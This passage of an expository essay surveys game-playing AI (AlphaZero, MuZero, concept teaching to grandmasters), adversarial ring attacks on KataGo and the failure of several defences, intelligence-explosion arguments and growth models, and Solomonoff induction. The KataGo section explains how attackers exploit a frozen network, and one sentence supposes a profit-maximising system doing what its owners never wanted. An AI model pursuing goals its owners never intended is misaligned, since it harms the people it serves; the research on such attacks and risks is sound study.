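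AlphaZero still used Samuel's idea of letting a deeper search correct a quick judgement, but its network could form its own terms instead of depending on a list from its makers. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. People and AlphaZero seem to have found some of the same things because both played to win the same game.

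AlphaZero still used the rules to work out which position each imagined move would lead to. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn this too. It combines three learned functions. The *representation* function turns the observed position into a list of numbers called the internal state. The *dynamics* function takes an internal state and a possible move, and produces the next internal state and any immediate reward. The *prediction* function takes an internal state and produces move probabilities and an estimate of the final result.

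To consider a move and a reply, MuZero applies the representation function once and the dynamics function twice, then uses the prediction function to estimate how good the outcome is. During this search, it gets no information about whether an imagined move is legal or whether the game has ended. MuZero is trained to predict results, rewards and good moves accurately, and its internal state doesn't have to resemble a board. It could therefore ignore anything that made no difference to these predictions.

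MuZero's model predicts the consequences of actions, unlike the harbour office's tide table. DeepMind withheld the rules of the game from MuZero's planning, but they still governed every game it learned from. During training, a program that applied the rules gave MuZero the legal moves in the actual position, updated the board after each move, and reported the winner.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

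AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. People could study that move afterwards, but it is much harder to identify the knowledge a program uses to produce many such moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such knowledge in AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and teach it to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

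They began with pairs of continuations, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one it rejected. At each step of a continuation, the network represents the position as a long list of numbers z. Schut and colleagues looked for another list v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) Such a v measures something that AlphaZero's plan increases, and Schut and colleagues treated it as a candidate concept. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

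Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They took a version that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest by checking whether features of AlphaZero's games described each concept better than features of human games did.

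Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
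| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so the result probably isn't pure luck.

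What the grandmasters learned is less clear. The study had no comparison group that worked on other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues, who call it a proof of concept, acknowledge that the training may simply have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They suggest that players at this level already look for unusual ideas, which makes priming less likely but does not rule it out.

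One puzzle shows how subtle the ideas were. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which makes up for the move White seems to waste. Several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

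People can follow this plan once they see it. It is harder to say what it has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not capture this. The grandmaster who worked on the concept still improved from none of four correct to two of four. The study is fairly good evidence that experts can learn to use some of a superhuman program's knowledge, and weaker evidence that they can put it into words. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues filtered for concepts that were easy to teach, and many of the rejected candidates may not have been knowledge.

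### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wiener pointed out that a trick that works once against a player with fixed weights will always work. This is also true of a very strong neural network once its training stops. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such tricks against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

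Researchers trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies during its search, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play good Go. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move. However, human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

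In Go, touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to it. An attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

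The weakness was difficult to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already part of KataGo's training. From December 2022 its developer started a small share of its practice games from positions containing rings, and the defended program never lost to the original attacker. After further training that used 8% as much computing as the defence, that attacker won 92% of its games. The developer added examples of newer attacks in February 2024, but another attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched deeply.

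The second defence was a nine-round arms race, in which Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender. The final defender could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. The team then trained a new attacker, which had not played any of the intermediate defenders, with less than 5% of the final defender's computing. It used yet another version of the ring and won 81% of its games when the defender used a moderate amount of search.

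The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with one that can compare distant parts directly. The new program reached professional level but also lost to ring attacks. Self-play is therefore a likely cause of the weakness. Two copies of the same program may never build the kind of ring that would expose their shared mistake, so training may not correct it. The attacks create a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it later meets.

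No human champion has to play millions of games against a trained opponent without learning from any of them, and a frozen copy of Lee Sedol might also have exploitable habits. But the blunders matter more than how the attackers found them, because a novice can learn to defend a ring of stones after a short explanation, whereas KataGo kept losing rings after training on many examples. Although KataGo plays ordinary games much better than any person, its model of Go lacks something that amateurs understand.

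### What games supply

Samuel chose draughts partly because its rules are definite and known, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules. Wiener emphasised that although a player may be unsure how to win a game, there is "no doubt whatever as to whether it has been won or lost". His example of a game without these advantages was the croquet in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules.

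A program can also lose a million games with no harm beyond the electricity used, but an engineer can't build a million tidal barrages to learn from the mistakes. Simulation is only a partial substitute. When AlphaZero plays itself, it plays real chess, because the rules define the game completely, so each result is new and correct information. A simulation of the tide produces only what its model already implies about the sea. If the model is wrong about the seabed, running it a million times will not reveal the mistake.

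Mathematics is closer to games, since Lean can check proofs exactly. Business has a much worse feedback signal, the information a learning system uses to judge whether one attempt was better than another. A company's profit this year may depend more on luck than on any decision, and a system that maximises profit may do things the owners never wanted. Self-play left a gap that amateurs can see even in Go, which has fixed rules, exact results and trials that are easy to repeat, so there is little reason to expect fewer gaps where the feedback is poorer.

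In all these programs, a learning procedure that people had set up improved the model. The programs changed their judgement of positions, but not the procedure itself. KataGo's developer changed the procedure by improving the network and the training. According to Wang and colleagues, these changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier systems such as ELF OpenGo. KataGo plays Go far better than its developer, but it can't design a Go program, which is the kind of ability Good's argument depends on.

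## Good's ultraintelligent machine

The machine that I. J. Good imagined would surpass people at designing programs as well as at playing games. In 1965 he opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His argument for an intelligence explosion takes only two sentences. With the steps separated, it is:

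1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

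Good's definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than any person. It is less clear that it could design something better than itself. Good presumably reasoned that people would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people could improve on their work. But his definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and no single person would have designed it. A machine could be a better designer than any engineer alive and still be a worse one than a company with thousands of engineers.

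Running many copies of the machine would close this gap. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. More researchers can't always make up for less talented ones, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticizes the usual growth models for implying that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. But every copy of Good's machine would be better than Radford, so a few thousand copies should be able to outdo a company.

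Even if each machine can design a better one, there need not be an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never end, but no machine is ever as much as 22% better than the first. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote his sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and reply that there may not be one if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short.

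### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument:

1. There will be AI that matches human intelligence.
2. If there is, AI that exceeds human intelligence will soon follow.
3. If there is AI that exceeds human intelligence, AI that is far beyond it will soon follow.
4. So there will be AI far beyond human intelligence.

By "far beyond" Chalmers meant at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He added the condition that nothing gets in the way. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) lists the obstacles Chalmers considered, including disasters, diminishing returns and a lack of inclination to continue. Both Chalmers and Hutter thought lack of inclination was the most likely obstacle.

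Chalmers's argument that AI more intelligent than people would lead to AI far more intelligent than people relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the gains compound, and after 73 generations the machines are about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. The thesis rules out gains that shrink from one generation to the next, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence for the thesis.

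Chalmers's evidence was that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing much. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The first is that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth improvement. The second is that Chalmers treats intelligence and skill at design as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

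Chalmers could answer the second objection by talking only about design ability. Thorstad replied that it wasn't obvious that Turing's machines had any. That reply is weaker now that AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. Thorstad's first objection still stands, since a machine that contributes to its successor may contribute less to the one after.

### Skill at a task and skill at improving

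Both arguments also apply to modelling. The way data, methods and computing power combine to make a good modeller is part of the world, so a machine that models everything better than people will also model this process better. It can use that model to build a better modeller, which will model the process even better.

The machine's ability has to be broad enough to cover its own construction, and KataGo's is too narrow for that. Because the machine also has to choose changes to a design, it needs a model of causes as well as the ability to forecast, just as the engineer planning a barrage does.

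Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that believers in an explosion confuse being good at a task with being good at improving at it. Samuel's draughts program illustrates the difference, because it never changed its own learning procedure. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), essentially arguing that improving AI is also a task and that a sufficiently general machine could do it.

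This is a good answer if the machine is ultraintelligent, because Good's definition covers every task. It is less helpful for real machines, whose abilities are uneven. Even a machine that is good at AI research may take longer to find each new improvement, as people often do.

### What would have to explode

Kevin Kelly, who called the intelligence explosion a "mythic state", also argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". He pointed out that a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which is more than any person can do.

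An explosion requires only that one ability, AI research, feeds back into itself. It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, so it could happen even though Kelly is right about squirrels. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help improve AI from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and their condition for AI research to keep accelerating depends only on the narrow ones. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, probably in work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. Machines might then become much better at designing AI and proving theorems, but only a little better at predicting what a barrage will do to an estuary. Kelly's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that machines will come to model the world better than people than against the claim that there will be an explosion.

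Hutter asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of minds that exist as software on computers that keep getting faster. If everything in that society speeds up equally, its members feel no change. Outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but their recorders would eventually be too slow to keep up. Perfectly compressed information also looks exactly like random noise, so Hutter doubted that outsiders would keep recognising the process as intelligent. He asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences it.

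The machines have become more intelligent if their models of the world have improved, and people can test that without following the machines' thoughts. They can ask for a prediction of next month's tides and compare it with the tides that occur, or ask for a proof and check it in Lean. The machines' messages to one another may look like noise, but the machines could still send people readable answers. Hutter thought they might feed outsiders information as fast as people could absorb it. His distinction between speed and intelligence, which Vinge had also drawn, is more important than whether the messages look like noise.

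People might still not understand how the machines reached their answers. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. In the *Speculations* he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### The growth equation

To put the argument into an equation, one needs a number for capability, C. Economists often avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by letting C stand for efficiency, or how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. The equation is

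dC/dt = kC^(1+s)

The left side is the speed at which C grows, k is a constant, and s is the net effect of two opposing forces. Better AI supplies more research, which speeds up progress, but the remaining discoveries are harder, which slows it down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the same form from a standard model of economic growth, with s = λ − β, where λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases and β measures how steeply difficulty rises as C grows.

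If s is zero, C doubles at regular intervals forever. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and s = 0.2. Since 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87, the second doubling takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1, and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to

12 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 93 months

so C passes every finite value in less than eight years. With s = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and there is no such date.

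| s | First ten doublings | Next ten | Ten after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8 years | 17 months | 4 months |
| 0 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 20 years | 81 years | 323 years |

Ten doublings multiply C by about a thousand. All three cases begin with the same 12-month doubling, so early progress is a poor guide to which one applies.

If design ability is proportional to intelligence and every generation takes the same time, the result is only the middle row. For an explosion, the generations have to get shorter or the gains larger. Yudkowsky combined the two in a 1996 argument that Hutter quotes. If researchers double computing speed every two years, and the researchers themselves run on the computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. In the equation this is s = 1, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The argument assumes that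 doubling the speed of a computer never gets harder. In an example of Nick Bostrom's, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit the equation with s at about 0.78.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects anything to become infinite. The equation includes no physical limits, but real machines need energy, get hot and are made of atoms. According to Thorstad, the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Hutter agreed that a literal singularity is probably physically impossible, but he thought computers were so far from the ultimate limits that they could change the world beyond recognition before reaching them. If so, the equation may describe the steep part of an S-shaped curve quite well but fail near the top.

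The steep part can also be short. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it became infinite in 2026. The title of their paper gave the day, Friday 13 November. The curve had described the past well, but birth rates then fell, and the population on that day was a little over eight billion.

Ord also points out that each generation takes time. The equation treats progress as continuous, but a new AI system has to be trained before it can help with the next, and Chan and colleagues note that this can take three months or more. In the example with s = 0.2, the eleventh doubling takes exactly three months, and later ones would have to be faster than a training run. Developers could avoid this limit for a while by improving a trained system instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently. But Ord shows that if generations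 never become shorter than some fixed time, C can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. It could still grow faster than any exponential.

The equation also treats k and s as constants, although either might change as people run out of experiments to speed up. C covers only what research can improve, so if some things are impossible for any predictor to model, a larger C won't help with them.

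### Harder discoveries and slow steps

Thorstad thinks s will turn negative, if it isn't already. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back: the easy ones are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in America, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because companies put in far more money and people. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen over that period. Thorstad argues that using machines as researchers wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the discoveries that remain.

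He is right that discoveries get harder, but the sign of s also depends on how much research the discoveries make possible. In those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. If the chips had been doing the research, and each doubling of transistors had doubled the amount they did, the supply of research would have grown far more than the difficulty. A field's research productivity can therefore fall steeply without ruling out an explosion.

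People did the research that improved chips, and Thorstad doubts that doubling a computer's transistors would double its intelligence. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

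This argument depends on the scale of measurement. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much in games between them. A program that gains 400 rating points every decade is therefore improving linearly when measured by rating, but exponentially when measured by odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and they now have one in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has been doubling every few months. But a machine that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice as much research.

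Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If machines speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but the last tenth gets no faster, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research the slow tenth might be human judgement, experiments or the delivery of new chips. Tadepalli accepts this but points out that the slow part can shrink. If machines learn to do most of the remaining tasks, so that the tenth becomes a hundredth, the limit rises from ten times to a hundred.

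In his model, acceleration lasts only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck, and becomes efficient enough to do them all. Efficiency matters because a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues note that software that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Machines may make the easy gains quickly and then slow down. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this to a robot that helps pick apples.

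Thorstad's most general complaint is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that defenders of the singularity have offered only a few suggestive remarks. It wouldn't be extraordinary for s to be slightly above zero now, but it would be for s to stay there while machines improved a millionfold. Neither Chalmers's story about Turing nor any trend so far is much evidence that it would.

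### Measured returns to research

Economists have tried to measure the balance between research and difficulty using a quantity called the returns to research, r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. In terms of the growth equation, r = λ/β, so r is above one exactly when s is above zero.

To see why r = 1 is the threshold, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If r = 1.5, doubling total research makes AI about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same computers do 2.8 times as much research per month. The next doubling requires only twice as much research as the last, so it takes less time. If r = 0.8, AI becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, so the next doubling takes longer.

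If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. To measure efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates based on training. Efficiency has multiplied by about 2.5 each year, and staff at leading AI companies by about 2.4. Converted to continuous growth rates, these figures give r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52.

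He compares this with earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by the research organisation Forethought. The Forethought work consists of two 2025 reports, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
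| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges include values below one. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, use Ho and Whitfill's figures. They calculate that if AI did all AI research, r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

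The result depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, but AI researchers also use computers for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that this computing power has tripled each year. If companies spend equally on both, Tadepalli's 1.07 falls to about 0.94. In an explosion driven by software alone, the supply of computers would stay fixed while the number of artificial researchers grew. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to study how far researchers can replace computing power, but their two models did not settle the question. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must.

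Tadepalli drew his uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both of his requirements held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the percentage depends on the ranges he chose. The more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two requirements in 80% of draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome, but existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

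### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

All these values of r describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number.

Suppose an AI system gains one point on this index. Its users do more research, which makes algorithms more efficient and raises the next system's score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is 1, so 15% more research eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient. They also estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency, so the gain is about 0.15 × 6.5, or roughly one point. If each point leads users to do 15% more research, it therefore produces about one more point.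 If research increases by less than that, each gain is smaller than the last.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that early coding tools had roughly no effect on productivity, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

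The conclusion could easily be wrong. If r for language models is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and the reported gain of 9% just passes it. That gain is also an average over 16 points. If most of it came with the last few points, as Cunningham and colleagues' remark about rising returns would suggest, the latest systems might be above the threshold even if the average is below it. On the other hand, if the staff's productivity only doubled, the average gain falls to about 4%.

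Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill admitted much of this in July, in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. They called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their verdict was the same in the version of 15 September, and METR's *Notes* list no later revision up to 16 November. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it, though their source for this is Cunningham's paper, not a separate measurement.

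The pace of AI progress may not soon reveal whether self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. An epidemic can pass this point while there are still few cases, and AI research could pass it before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below one, if companies keep adding people and computers.

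A better calculation would require figures for how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to running AI researchers. The closest information came from OpenAI, which announced in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but did not say what the share was.

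## Proofs and arguments that some things cannot be modelled

Mathematicians have proved that no predictor can learn everything, and some philosophers have argued that machines in particular will never model minds or societies. The mathematical limit applies to people as well as machines, so it doesn't stop machines from modelling the world better than people do. Only a limit that applies to machines and not to people, as these philosophers propose, would challenge the singularity hypothesis.

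### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Around 1960 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a way of predicting data that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. The data are a string of bits, such as a record with a 1 for each hour when the tide rose and a 0 for each hour when it fell. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular L-bit program is 2^(−L). Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, defines the probability of a string as the chance that a random program's output will begin with it. This probability is the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs whose output begins with the string, so short programs add far more to it than long ones.

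For example, suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 35-bit program prints 01 five times and then only 1s (both lengths are invented). The shorter program has 2^15 = 32,768 times the weight of the longer one. If no other programs fitted the data, the predictor would give a probability of 99.997% that the next bit is 0. If the next bit were 1, the shorter program would no longer fit, and the predictor would use only the longer one.

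Many real processes are partly random, so the best anyone can do is get the probabilities right. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his predictor does this well if the true process has a short program:

expected total of (P − μ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here μ is the true probability that the next bit is a 1, P is the predictor's probability, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. The total covers every prediction, however long the data continue. This form of the bound, from Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, omits a constant that depends on the choice of computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large because it sums the errors on both possible next bits.

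If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor makes at most about 34,700 errors that large, even if it runs forever. Over the first million predictions, the typical error is at most about two percentage points. A process with a K of 1,000 bits is fairly simple. For example, a tide table that adds up 40 waves, with ten bits for each wave's size and ten for its delay, needs 800 bits for those numbers alone.

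K can also jump when the subject changes. In Solomonoff's example, someone asks the predictor about algebra until its errors are small, then asks about linguistics. A program that can answer both kinds of question is much longer than one that can answer only the first, so the bound allows many new errors. K also depends on the programming language. Solomonoff suggested building a researcher's existing knowledge into the language as short definitions, which would shorten the true program and reduce the errors.

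Real data may also be only partly regular. The Moon's effect on a harbour follows a rule, but the wind's effect may not. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which only some of the bits follow a computable pattern. Earlier work had shown that the predictor's error on those bits shrinks to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the sum of the errors still grows without limit, although the sum of their squares does not. For example, the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, but the squares of these numbers add up to about 1.64. So the predictor learns the pattern, but sometimes very slowly.

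### Why no computer can run it

To make a prediction, Solomonoff's method has to find and sum over all the programs whose output matches the data. Some programs print the first few bits and then keep running without output. After a billion such steps, a program may print the next bit on the following step, or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine which will happen, so nobody can be sure that the sum includes every matching program.

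A computer can approximate the sum by running more and more programs for longer and longer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a procedure of this kind eventually settles on the right probabilities. But there is no general way to tell how close the current estimate is.

Choosing actions is harder than predicting. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an imaginary agent, AIXI, that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of its actions and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that no procedure converges on AIXI's choices, even with unlimited time, but that a procedure can converge on choices that are almost as good.

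Practical systems approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor by learning. Suppose a neural network trains on data from many sources, each chosen with some probability w. The network with the best possible score weighs the sources by Bayes' rule, and if each source has a w of about 2^(−K), the result is Solomonoff's predictor. Real networks fall short of the best score by some amount η, measured in bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that the extra error this causes is at most proportional to η when averaged over all the sources, but can be as large as η/w, or roughly η × 2^K, for a single source.

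The proof uses histories that are rare in training. Suppose a particular run of data has a one in a million chance of occurring, and a network predicts perfectly except that after this run it makes its next 1,000 predictions by tossing a coin. On average this adds at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 bits to its loss, too little to notice in a test score. But if a source always begins with that run and is perfectly predictable afterwards, the network gets about half of the next 1,000 predictions wrong.

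KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which it had rarely or never met in self-play, looks much like this. Li and Teng's theorem also suggests the usual remedy of putting more of the rare cases into training. By the theorem, if no source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error grows at most in proportion to log C + Cη. But the remedy requires somebody to know which rare cases will matter, and KataGo's developer was repeatedly surprised.

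These limits apply to people as well as machines. People can't add up infinitely many programs either, and the theorem about rare cases holds whether the predictor is a network or a brain.

### Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that any predictor that is almost as general and that a computer can run must be complicated.

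His proof starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence of bits to defeat it. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts after seeing the bits before it, so the predictor is wrong every time. If it gives probabilities instead of definite answers, choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability keeps it from doing much better than a coin toss.

The program that produces this sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its answers. If the predictor is 500 bits long and the instruction is 20, the sequence has a program of 520 bits. So a 500-bit predictor can't learn every sequence with a program of up to 520 bits. In general, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long.

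The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument in 1963 against the idea of a universal learning machine. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) generalises this argument to show that Solomonoff's approach can't meet two plausible requirements for making a universal predictor computable. He also questions whether the approach justifies preferring simple hypotheses and whether it is a good ideal for machine learning.

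Legg's theorem still allows a simple predictor to learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right. Legg also shows that one fairly short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. In practice, therefore, nobody could generate a sequence that requires a long predictor.

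But that short predictor is too slow to use. After 100 bits of data, it has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. In practice, running time limits predictors much more than program length does. Modern neural networks contain billions of numbers, and human DNA contains about six billion bits, so both machines and people have plenty of complexity in Legg's sense.

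By Legg's second theorem, mathematicians cannot prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that a particular predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits. If they could, someone could write a short program to go through all possible proofs from those axioms, stop at the first one that establishes this about any predictor, and print that predictor. The program would need to contain only the axioms, instructions for searching and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. It would be a very short description of the predictor, which would contradict the first theorem, because that theorem implies that such a predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits.

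Legg estimates that proofs of this kind become impossible when n is on the order of 1,000 bits. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, about one sentence. He concludes that beyond this point people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

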